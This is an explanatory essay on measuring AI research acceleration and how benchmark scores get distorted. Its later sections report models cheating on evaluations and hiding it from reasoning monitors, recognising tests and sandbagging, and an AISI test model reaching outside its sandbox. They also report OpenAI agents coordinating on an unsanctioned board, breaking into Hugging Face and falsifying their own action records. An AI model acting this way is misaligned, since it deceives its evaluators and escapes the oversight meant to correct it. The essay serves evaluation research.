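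Cotra's rough total, after several months of faster progress, is a researcher speedup of about 10 times. If the pace of progress again grows as a power of the speedup, the various estimates of what a doubling requires give these results for a speedup of 12:

| Estimate | Speedup needed to double the pace | Pace implied by a speedup of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | about 3.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Redwood Research | about 5 times | 2.9 times |
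| Cotra | about 10 times | 2.1 times |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research interprets it | about 40 times | 1.6 times |

If Cotra's estimate is right, the Slack polls and METR's factor of two agree almost exactly. If Kwa's estimate is right, a true speedup of 12 would have nearly quadrupled the pace, so the staff were probably overestimating the speedup. We can't tell from the polls which estimate is right, because nobody has measured the researcher speedup independently.

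### What the launch record missed

The public usually dates a model from its launch. METR instead dated each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which let METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

In an invented example, a company's scores rose by 12 points a year until January, when its best released model scored 150. In September it releases a model that scores 162, and in October most of its staff start using an unreleased one that scores 168. Based on released models alone, the gain is 12 points in eight months, or 18 a year, which is 1.5 times the old pace. With the internal model included, it is 18 points in nine months, or 24 a year, which is twice the old pace.

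The real difference was smaller. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was about 1.7 times in the document Anthropic had published alongside a Haiku model, and adding the newest internal models raised it to about 1.9. Both figures are well inside METR's interval.

The internal models gave a clearer picture of the trend. Mowshowitz concedes that with released models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then kept rising at the old rate. The newer internal models kept to the faster pace, which made a lasting speedup more plausible.

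Outsiders had some warning. About six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz was surprised that the assessment surprised so many people, including METR's team, which had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule Kwa used, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. These informed observers changed their minds after an outside group examined the data, although Anthropic had already published similar numbers.

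### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has an early-warning threshold for AI research. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the threshold has two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

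Anthropic assesses such dangers in periodic risk reports. Its 186-page report, published on 14 August, covered February to July. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that it did so with noticeably less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had become saturated. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

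METR saw a private version of the August report that was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

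In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its assessment, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

None of the published methods can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the outcome depends on what a company does when it is unsure. In the same month, OpenAI tightened its security around Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached Critical. Under the same rule, Anthropic would have treated the threshold as crossed.

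Two details favour Anthropic. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. That ratio is lower than the total acceleration whenever other factors also speed up the work, and it was only about 1.7 by METR's October figures. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 and warned that Anthropic might have been unusually slow then. For example, if the average rate in that period was 10 points a year and the fastest sustained rate was 12, a current rate of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest.

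Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The published numbers make this plausible but not certain. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, a much stronger warning than the public had received in August.

METR's review appeared 12 weeks after the August report. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier rate, it made as much progress in those weeks as it would previously have made in nearly six months. An early-warning threshold is much less useful to outsiders if they learn that late how close a company was to crossing it.

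### An earlier report that fell short

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on the same question. In a February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its original review, published on 8 May, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of Anthropic's case came from a survey of employees who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", which matters more in a small survey.

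METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do research entirely by itself. Six months later, METR estimated that something close to this was happening.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the February report. METR also recommended a larger and more detailed survey and other evidence that could give earlier warning.

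Anthropic planned to revise the public report, and METR wrote an updated review to match, but advised readers to refer to the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that outsiders couldn't see. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company. An ordinary reader could have noticed that the survey was small, but could have checked little of the rest.

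### Whether Anthropic should have redacted so much

According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

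This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. If METR had published a measurement showing which training methods had worked best, every competitor could have put its computing power into those methods, and the whole industry might have sped up. The best evidence of whether Anthropic is accelerating may often also reveal how it is doing so. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but would accept them if the assessment couldn't have happened otherwise.

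One argument against the redactions is that outsiders can't tell whether each one was necessary. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in what investors learned about its research. That is a good reason to want someone other than the company to decide what stays secret, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic misused its rights.

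METR also has an interest here, because its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, as it acknowledged. An assessor that depends on invitations may soften its criticism without meaning to. METR published disagreements with Anthropic in May and November, which suggests that this pressure has not silenced it, but readers can't see what it might otherwise have written.

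METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that the estimates of algorithmic progress exist and that METR relied on them. Without the right to disclose this, METR would have had to present the AECI result as if it were nearly the whole case.

Companies don't always redact this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report examined whether AI agents might operate inside these companies without permission, which a company can probably discuss without revealing how to train a better model. The pace of research is harder to discuss openly, so outsiders may have to trust assessors most on this question, where they also have the least other evidence.

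### What the companies now allow

Anthropic and OpenAI have since made longer-term arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

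OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, so one assessor's blind spots matter less, and a company that offends one assessor still has to deal with the others. Anthropic's gives a single group wider access, which helps when the evidence is spread across many teams. Under both arrangements, the company controls redactions and outsiders don't see the evidence itself. The word "narrow" doesn't clearly limit those redactions, since a few small cuts could remove the most informative numbers.

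A requested delay could matter as much as a redaction when models change every few months. Even without a formal request, findings from inside a company can take months to reach the public. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that the results describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July, three months earlier. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working system, but METR has not verified this.

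### Proposals for fuller disclosure

The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea. He thinks legislators should want to see METR's full text and everything else the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, know about the subject. A subpoena would override the company's choice of what to show, and if Congress kept the material confidential, competitors wouldn't learn how to go faster.

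It would also have drawbacks. Someone might leak the material, and legislators would need technical staff to interpret evidence that METR and Anthropic themselves found ambiguous. If Congress subpoenaed only companies that had invited assessors in, other companies would have a reason not to invite them. A standing rule for every leading developer would avoid penalising companies that volunteered.

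A milder option already exists at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can request an external review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not done so for the August report and urged it to do so next time. A review requested by the trust would depend less on management's goodwill, but the public would see more of the evidence only if the trust insisted on it.

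Companies could also publish more without revealing their methods. For each of its internal measures, Anthropic could set the earlier average to 100 and publish only the change since then. Outsiders would see whether the measures that METR relied on had doubled or had risen by a tenth, though not what they measured. Some figures might still reveal something to competitors, and Anthropic could share those in confidence with a government body or a second assessor. A second assessor with the same evidence would be particularly useful for checking the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, since METR's team are the only outsiders who have judged it.

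## How developers and models can distort the scores

A second assessor could check how METR or a company interprets the evidence, but the scores in that evidence may already be distorted. Developers have a reason to want high scores when they sell a model and low scores when the model is near a capability threshold. One company can have both reasons at once, for different tests of the same model. Models can also distort scores, by getting credit for work they haven't done or by doing worse than they could.

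| What happens | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The developer trains on test problems or close relatives | Score too high |
| The developer publishes only its best results | Score too high |
| The developer limits elicitation | Score too low |
| The model exploits the scoring | Score too high, unless testers notice |
| The model recognises a test of its conduct and behaves better | Model looks too safe |
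| The model sandbags | Score too low |

Much of this can happen without any intent to mislead. A developer that trains a model on much of the public internet may include test answers by accident, and the score will be just as wrong as if it had included them on purpose.

### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's problems or answers. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues that OpenAI released in August 2024, was easily contaminated because its tasks come from open-source projects that many developers train on. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites two problems, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

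Contamination raises scores. To find out what models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question them across 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only one task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the wording of the fix and the line numbers it changed.

Faulty tests lower the scores. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One test, for example, required a function name that wasn't in the task description, so many correct repairs would fail. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could honestly score above 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

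GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a required detail that appeared in the software's release notes but not in the task. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task test, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Contamination could therefore explain a gain of that size, although OpenAI didn't estimate how much of the rise it caused.

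OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found that 200 of the 731 public tasks were broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

The best models' scores on this test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would have scored about 73% by the first count and 66% by the second, so at least 8 or 14 points of the 80.3%, depending on the count, must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests that missed part of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair could pass. Others rejected correct repairs. Broken tasks can therefore both inflate and deflate a coding score by a lot, and the total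 doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Could a developer game METR's chart?

Training on problems that closely resemble test problems is harder to detect than training on the test problems themselves. *How to game the METR plot* explains how such training could raise a model's time horizon. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's collection had only 14 tasks of that length. A public paper gives each task's topic, and most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs. A developer could write similar problems, or buy them from a contractor, and train a model on them.

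A few extra successes would be enough. Each of the 14 tasks accounts for about seven percentage points of the success rate in that range, and small differences in success rate produce much larger differences in horizon.

The argument shows that narrow training could raise the headline number. It isn't evidence that anyone has done it for that purpose, and the post contains no such accusation. Developers have commercial reasons to train on these skills, and according to the post, OpenAI has openly targeted them in its Codex coding models. A model trained this way is better at such tasks. The horizon misleads readers only if they assume that the model has improved as much at everything else, which is the post's main complaint.

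METR's comparison of public and private tasks can't settle whether training aimed at its tasks has inflated the scores. The comparison might reveal that a model had memorised the tasks METR published in full, but it could miss training on practice problems that a developer wrote from the descriptions of the other tasks. The January 2026 revision is slightly better evidence. GPT-5's time horizon rose when METR added new tasks, whereas it should have fallen if the model's training had targeted the old collection. But most of the old tasks remained, and the new mix may have suited recent models, so narrow training could still have contributed to GPT-5's result.

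### Publishing the best of many results

A developer can also raise its published score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The study combined data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025.

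"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test versions privately and withdraw any scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and the random error in each rating had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best rating would be about 20 points too high on average. With three versions, it would be about 8 points too high.

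If the versions differ in quality, part of the best one's lead is real, and finding the best version is a legitimate reason to test. But this defence works only if the public gets the version that earned the score, and the Arena didn't guarantee that.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies with more models in the Arena received more of its data, which they could use for training. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

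"The Leaderboard Illusion" discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The paper recommends that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions a company can test at once, suggesting three. Permanent publication is the stronger measure, because readers could then see how many attempts lay behind the best result.

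Llama 4 is also the clearest case of a developer choosing results to make a model look better. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Readers who saw all those scores under one name would have thought the model was better than any single model Meta had.

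This kind of distortion may not be typical. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for it by comparing nine benchmarks that developers report publicly with ten that they don't. If developers trained for the reported ones or chose them to look good, their models should seem more capable on those. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect. It would also miss any training that raised scores on both groups.

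### Getting a low score

A developer whose model is near a capability threshold could keep its score down by giving it poor tools or a small budget. The effect can be large even when nobody intends it. In November 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, using its own harness. With OpenAI's Codex harness, METR's preliminary estimate was below one hour. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, and METR suspected that Codex suited slightly different work. A developer that reported only the lower figure could still truthfully say that it had tested the model with its own product.

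Readers of company reports usually can't tell whether a low score reflects deliberate underperformance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM. Many reports gave some basic information about elicitation, but readers may need more detail to judge whether a result was close to the model's true ability. The paper suggests that developers may have left out details because of practical constraints or because they didn't think them important. Poor reporting is therefore weak evidence of deliberate underperformance, though it would also hide any that occurred.

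### When models cheat

A model can earn credit by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking its rules, and the more often it does so, the more its score depends on how testers count those attempts. METR (2026) ran into this in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

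| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may give too low a figure because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others partly on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, so it had to rely on the developer for evidence it should have been able to get from its own test.

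Even a small amount of cheating can inflate a score. METR had an AI monitor check 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers judged that 14 of them, about 4% of the attempts checked, were real cheating. Marking those 14 as failures cut the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

AISI has looked for the same behaviour in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat, GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of its attempts. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates include failed attempts to cheat, and they are minimums because AISI's monitor may miss some cases. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that staff review records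 by hand before publishing a capability result, and that as far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated one.

AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks also matters. An outsider therefore can't use cheating rates from two evaluators to decide which company's models are more honest.

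Faulty tests seem to prompt some of the worst behaviour. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model was so persistent in trying to get round the problem that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Something similar happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to communicate and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of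 them joined the attack.

OpenAI had unknowingly given many of these agents impossible tasks. They could pass only by deceiving or tampering with the scoring program, and they worked together to find a method that would help them all. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents believed that the scorer would examine how they had reached their answers. As METR understood it, OpenAI hadn't built that check, so the agents could have passed by cheating in a much simpler way.

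Some agents also learned to falsify parts of the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated, all of it on a small scale. Evaluators rely on these records to detect cheating, so this could become a serious problem if models get better at it.

The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 very long records and left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable, so the 7% is approximate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own report covers the events before and after the attack, but METR didn't check that account.

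### Recognising a test, and failing on purpose

A model might behave better during a test of its conduct because it recognises the test, and its developer would then overestimate how safe it is. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it might be in such a test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that Sol recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised just as many but wrote about it less often.

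Evidence that a model recognised a test doesn't prove that it behaved differently as a result. In tests for OpenAI, GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.46% of cases, about half o3's rate of 5.12%. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research withdrew an earlier suggestion of clear evidence that GPT-5 had avoided deception because it recognised the tests. If recognising the tests did make GPT-5 less deceptive, the difference between the two rates overstates how much more honest it is in ordinary use.

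GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour included cheating and concealing what it had done. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this, since that suggested the company would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less bad behaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide it.

Sandbagging is especially hard to rule out because a model that fails deliberately may look just like one that lacks the ability. METR looked for signs of it in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning, including 31 attempts at machine learning research tasks, and found none. But its monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples. At that detection rate, finding nothing in 31 attempts is consistent with sandbagging in up to about 12% of similar attempts, even if a sandbagging model always wrote down what it was doing. METR put more weight on the model's results fitting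 both the trend and its scores on other benchmarks. A model would have had to underperform consistently across all of them to produce the same pattern.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping tasks secret is the most direct protection against contamination, and OpenAI now favours benchmarks with privately written tasks. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a test. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* could count METR's tasks only because METR had published information about them. If a third of the tasks in a secret test were broken, outsiders would have to rely on its owner to find and report the problem.

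Secret test tasks are also not completely secret, because testers have to send them to the model. METR's access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning came without "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the developer keeps no copy of what testers send, so OpenAI could have stored the tasks. An evaluator could reduce both problems by insisting on zero data retention, letting a second evaluator inspect the tasks in confidence, and publishing the tasks after retiring them.

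Reading a model's reasoning can reveal cheating that doesn't show in its score. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Asking them afterwards also worked poorly, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Developers also decide whether testers see the full reasoning, and AISI didn't have that access for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If a developer trains a model to keep suspicious remarks out of its reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding such training for this reason.

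Review also takes time and money. METR estimates that its investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. AISI warns that checking for cheating delays reliable results, and that evaluators may not have time for it if companies release models faster.

Developers can also give written assurances about things that testers cannot see. METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR left the checklist's exact wording out of the public report, but Sato, who took questions about it on LessWrong, wrote that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions.

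METR published more detail three months later, when it summarised OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that it had shared any elicitation methods known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and didn't verify them.

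Companies can give assurances with little effort, and giving a false one is riskier than staying silent because an employee or a later investigation could expose it. But assurances cover only what the company knows. A developer that had never looked for a better way to elicit an ability could honestly say it had none to share. Outsiders also need the exact wording of an assurance to hold a company to it.

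Independent reruns mean readers don't have to take the developer's word for a score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, reports results from Epoch's own runs on 484 of the 500 tasks and labels the benchmark "Flawed". *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores on some benchmarks than the models' creators did. The gap may come from a different harness rather than dishonesty, but publishing both results at least shows readers that the choice of harness matters.

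Rerunning a contaminated test doesn't help, because a model that has memorised the answers will do well whoever runs it. If the second tester copies the developer's settings, a rerun also won't reveal that those settings failed to bring out the model's full ability. A rerun is more useful when the tester writes new tasks and chooses the tools independently, but this costs much more. Outsiders also can't rerun tests on an internal model unless the company gives them access.

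None of these measures stops a company from choosing which results to emphasise after seeing them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* recommends that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in a model's risk. A company that had done so would find it harder to explain away an unwelcome score or quietly drop the test. It would also lose some flexibility, since a test chosen months earlier may be saturated by the time the model is ready.

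## How readers use and misread the numbers

Readers can misread even an accurate number, and the best-documented case is METR's time-horizon chart. In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called it the most misunderstood graph in AI, in an explanation that METR praised as "particularly nuanced". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the magazine used the phrase again in November, when METR added longer tasks. Thomas Kwa, one of the chart's main authors, had already listed common misreadings in a January note for METR.

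### Hours of human work

The most literal misreading is that an AI with a 12-hour horizon can work alone for 12 hours. In a 2025 post about the new chart, Todd explained the measure correctly but then wrote about "the time horizon over which AI models can act" and agents that might one day act indefinitely.

Kwa defines the horizon as the amount of serial human labour (one person's work, done step by step) that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs. On AISI's hardest network test, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4, so judging them by hours of unsupervised running would make the slower model look better.

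The difference matters more as horizons grow. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do so with no feedback. Kwa thinks the question has no right answer because METR's collection had no tasks in which a person and a model exchange several messages.

### "Twice as good"

Sky News reported, in a story carried by Coast FM as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), that according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Even Thompson (2026), who set out to correct myths about METR's chart in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, made a similar error, writing that models seemed to be doubling "their ability to do complex and useful tasks" every three to four months.

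When a model's time horizon doubles, the tasks at the edge of its ability become twice as long. With the slope METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, this multiplies the model's odds of success on any given task by about 1.5. On a task that was at the edge of its ability, the success rate rises from 50% to 60%, which is a real improvement, but few people would call it "twice as good". Equal steps on the chart also aren't equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

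*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that a higher benchmark score is evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how many times better. A small increase in score could reflect a huge gain in ability or a trivial one.

Academic authors have also read too much into the chart. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) divided METR's 80% time horizons by GPT-4's, labelled the result "AI capabilities", and projected the trend to the end of 2030. It fitted the trend line to only the 10 models, out of 32, with "gpt" in their names. On a similar index of 50% horizons, Opus 4.6 would score about 180. Nobody knows what it would mean for a model to be 180 times as capable as GPT-4, but a horizon of 12 hours instead of 4 minutes on METR's software tasks has a definite meaning.

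The two news stories also give different doubling times because they cover different periods. One gives the average since 2019, seven months, and the other gives the recent pace, three to four months. A quantity that doubles every seven months multiplies by about 3.3 in a year, and one that doubles every four months multiplies by 8, so a doubling time is of little use without the dates it covers.

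### From half the tasks to half the jobs

Todd's 2025 post predicted that if the trend continued, AI would manage multi-week tasks with 50% reliability by late 2028, and would be able to "tackle half of multi-month projects" two years later. A reader could easily conclude that companies could then hand half of all such projects to AI. The first myth Thompson lists is broader still, that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs.

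METR's tasks come mostly from software and research. Kwa reports that horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at processing what was on the screen. He estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for real-world coffee making at about two minutes. Even within software, task length may not predict what an AI can do. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa can't explain this result, since price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs.

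Reliability is the other obstacle. Todd expected a model with a multi-week horizon to do multi-day tasks with close to 100% reliability. If its success curve had the same slope as Opus 4.6's, a model with a horizon of four working weeks would succeed on about 75% of three-day tasks. Kwa notes that some work isn't worth automating below a success rate of 98%. METR's data can't pin down the top of the curve, so the 98% horizon of about one minute that Opus 4.6's curve implies means very little. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon, but its whole collection had 228. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

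An agent with a 50% success rate can still be very useful if someone checks its work, as a reader points out in a comment under Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Suppose a job takes a person 16 hours. An agent tries it first, and the person spends 2 hours checking the result, then redoes the job from scratch if the agent has failed. On average the person spends 2 + 0.5 × 16 = 10 hours, a saving of 6. If checking takes 8 hours, the saving disappears. If nobody checks, half the results are wrong, which is why the commenter says unsupervised commercial use requires a success rate of 95% to 99.9%.

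For similar reasons, doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. Kwa expects a better model to need help less often but to fail in more complicated ways. Suppose a person has to step in five times on a project instead of ten, but each fix takes 45 minutes instead of 30. The person's time falls from 5 hours to 3 hours 45 minutes, which is only a quarter less, although the number of fixes has halved.

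### Whether danger doubles too

Readers may also apply the chart's scale to danger. The Sky News report quotes a METR researcher who, after the Opus 4.6 result, told old college friends to expect something "many orders of magnitude more chaotic than anything the world has experienced". The researcher, who also posted the note on social media, may have been partly exaggerating. Taken literally, the note applies the chart's kind of scale to chaos, which METR hasn't measured.

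Danger could grow much more slowly or much faster than the horizon. If an attack on a computer network takes a skilled person 20 hours, doubling a model's horizon from 20 hours to 40 raises its success rate from 50% to 60%, and better defences could cancel that gain. But if models became able to run most of AI research by themselves, one more doubling might matter more than all the earlier ones, and the chart can't show which doubling that would be.

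### Mistaking uncertainty for a slowdown

Some readers make the opposite mistake. The same Sky News report rightly warned that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, but its conclusion that progress "could just as easily be slowing down" doesn't follow. If the best model's horizon had followed the old trend of doubling every seven months, it would have grown from GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025 to about 6.5 hours in February 2026. METR's corrected interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a slowdown was possible, but most of the interval was above the old trend. METR's Joel Becker said in the same report that progress seemed to be accelerating.

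An uncertain data point is weaker evidence against a trend than it appears, because the trend depends on many models. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, errors large enough to more than double one model's horizon barely changed the doubling time.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) offers a more careful case for doubt. It suggests that the basic abilities of language models levelled off and that the later gains came from adding reasoning, which would also level off in time. To support this, it fits METR's data with an S-shaped curve:

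h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the rise is and when it happens. The curve bends at its inflection point, after which the horizon grows by fewer hours each month. The fit minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, so a one-hour error counts the same for a model with a horizon of minutes as for one with a horizon of hours. The few strongest models therefore largely determine where the curve bends.

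Later results don't fit a bend in 2025. By METR's figures, the longest time horizon grew by about half an hour a month between August and November 2025, and by about three hours a month between February and November 2026. These figures are rough, partly because METR changed its tasks, and they can't rule out a later bend.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, accepted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. By November the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, though the slowdown could still come in 2027.

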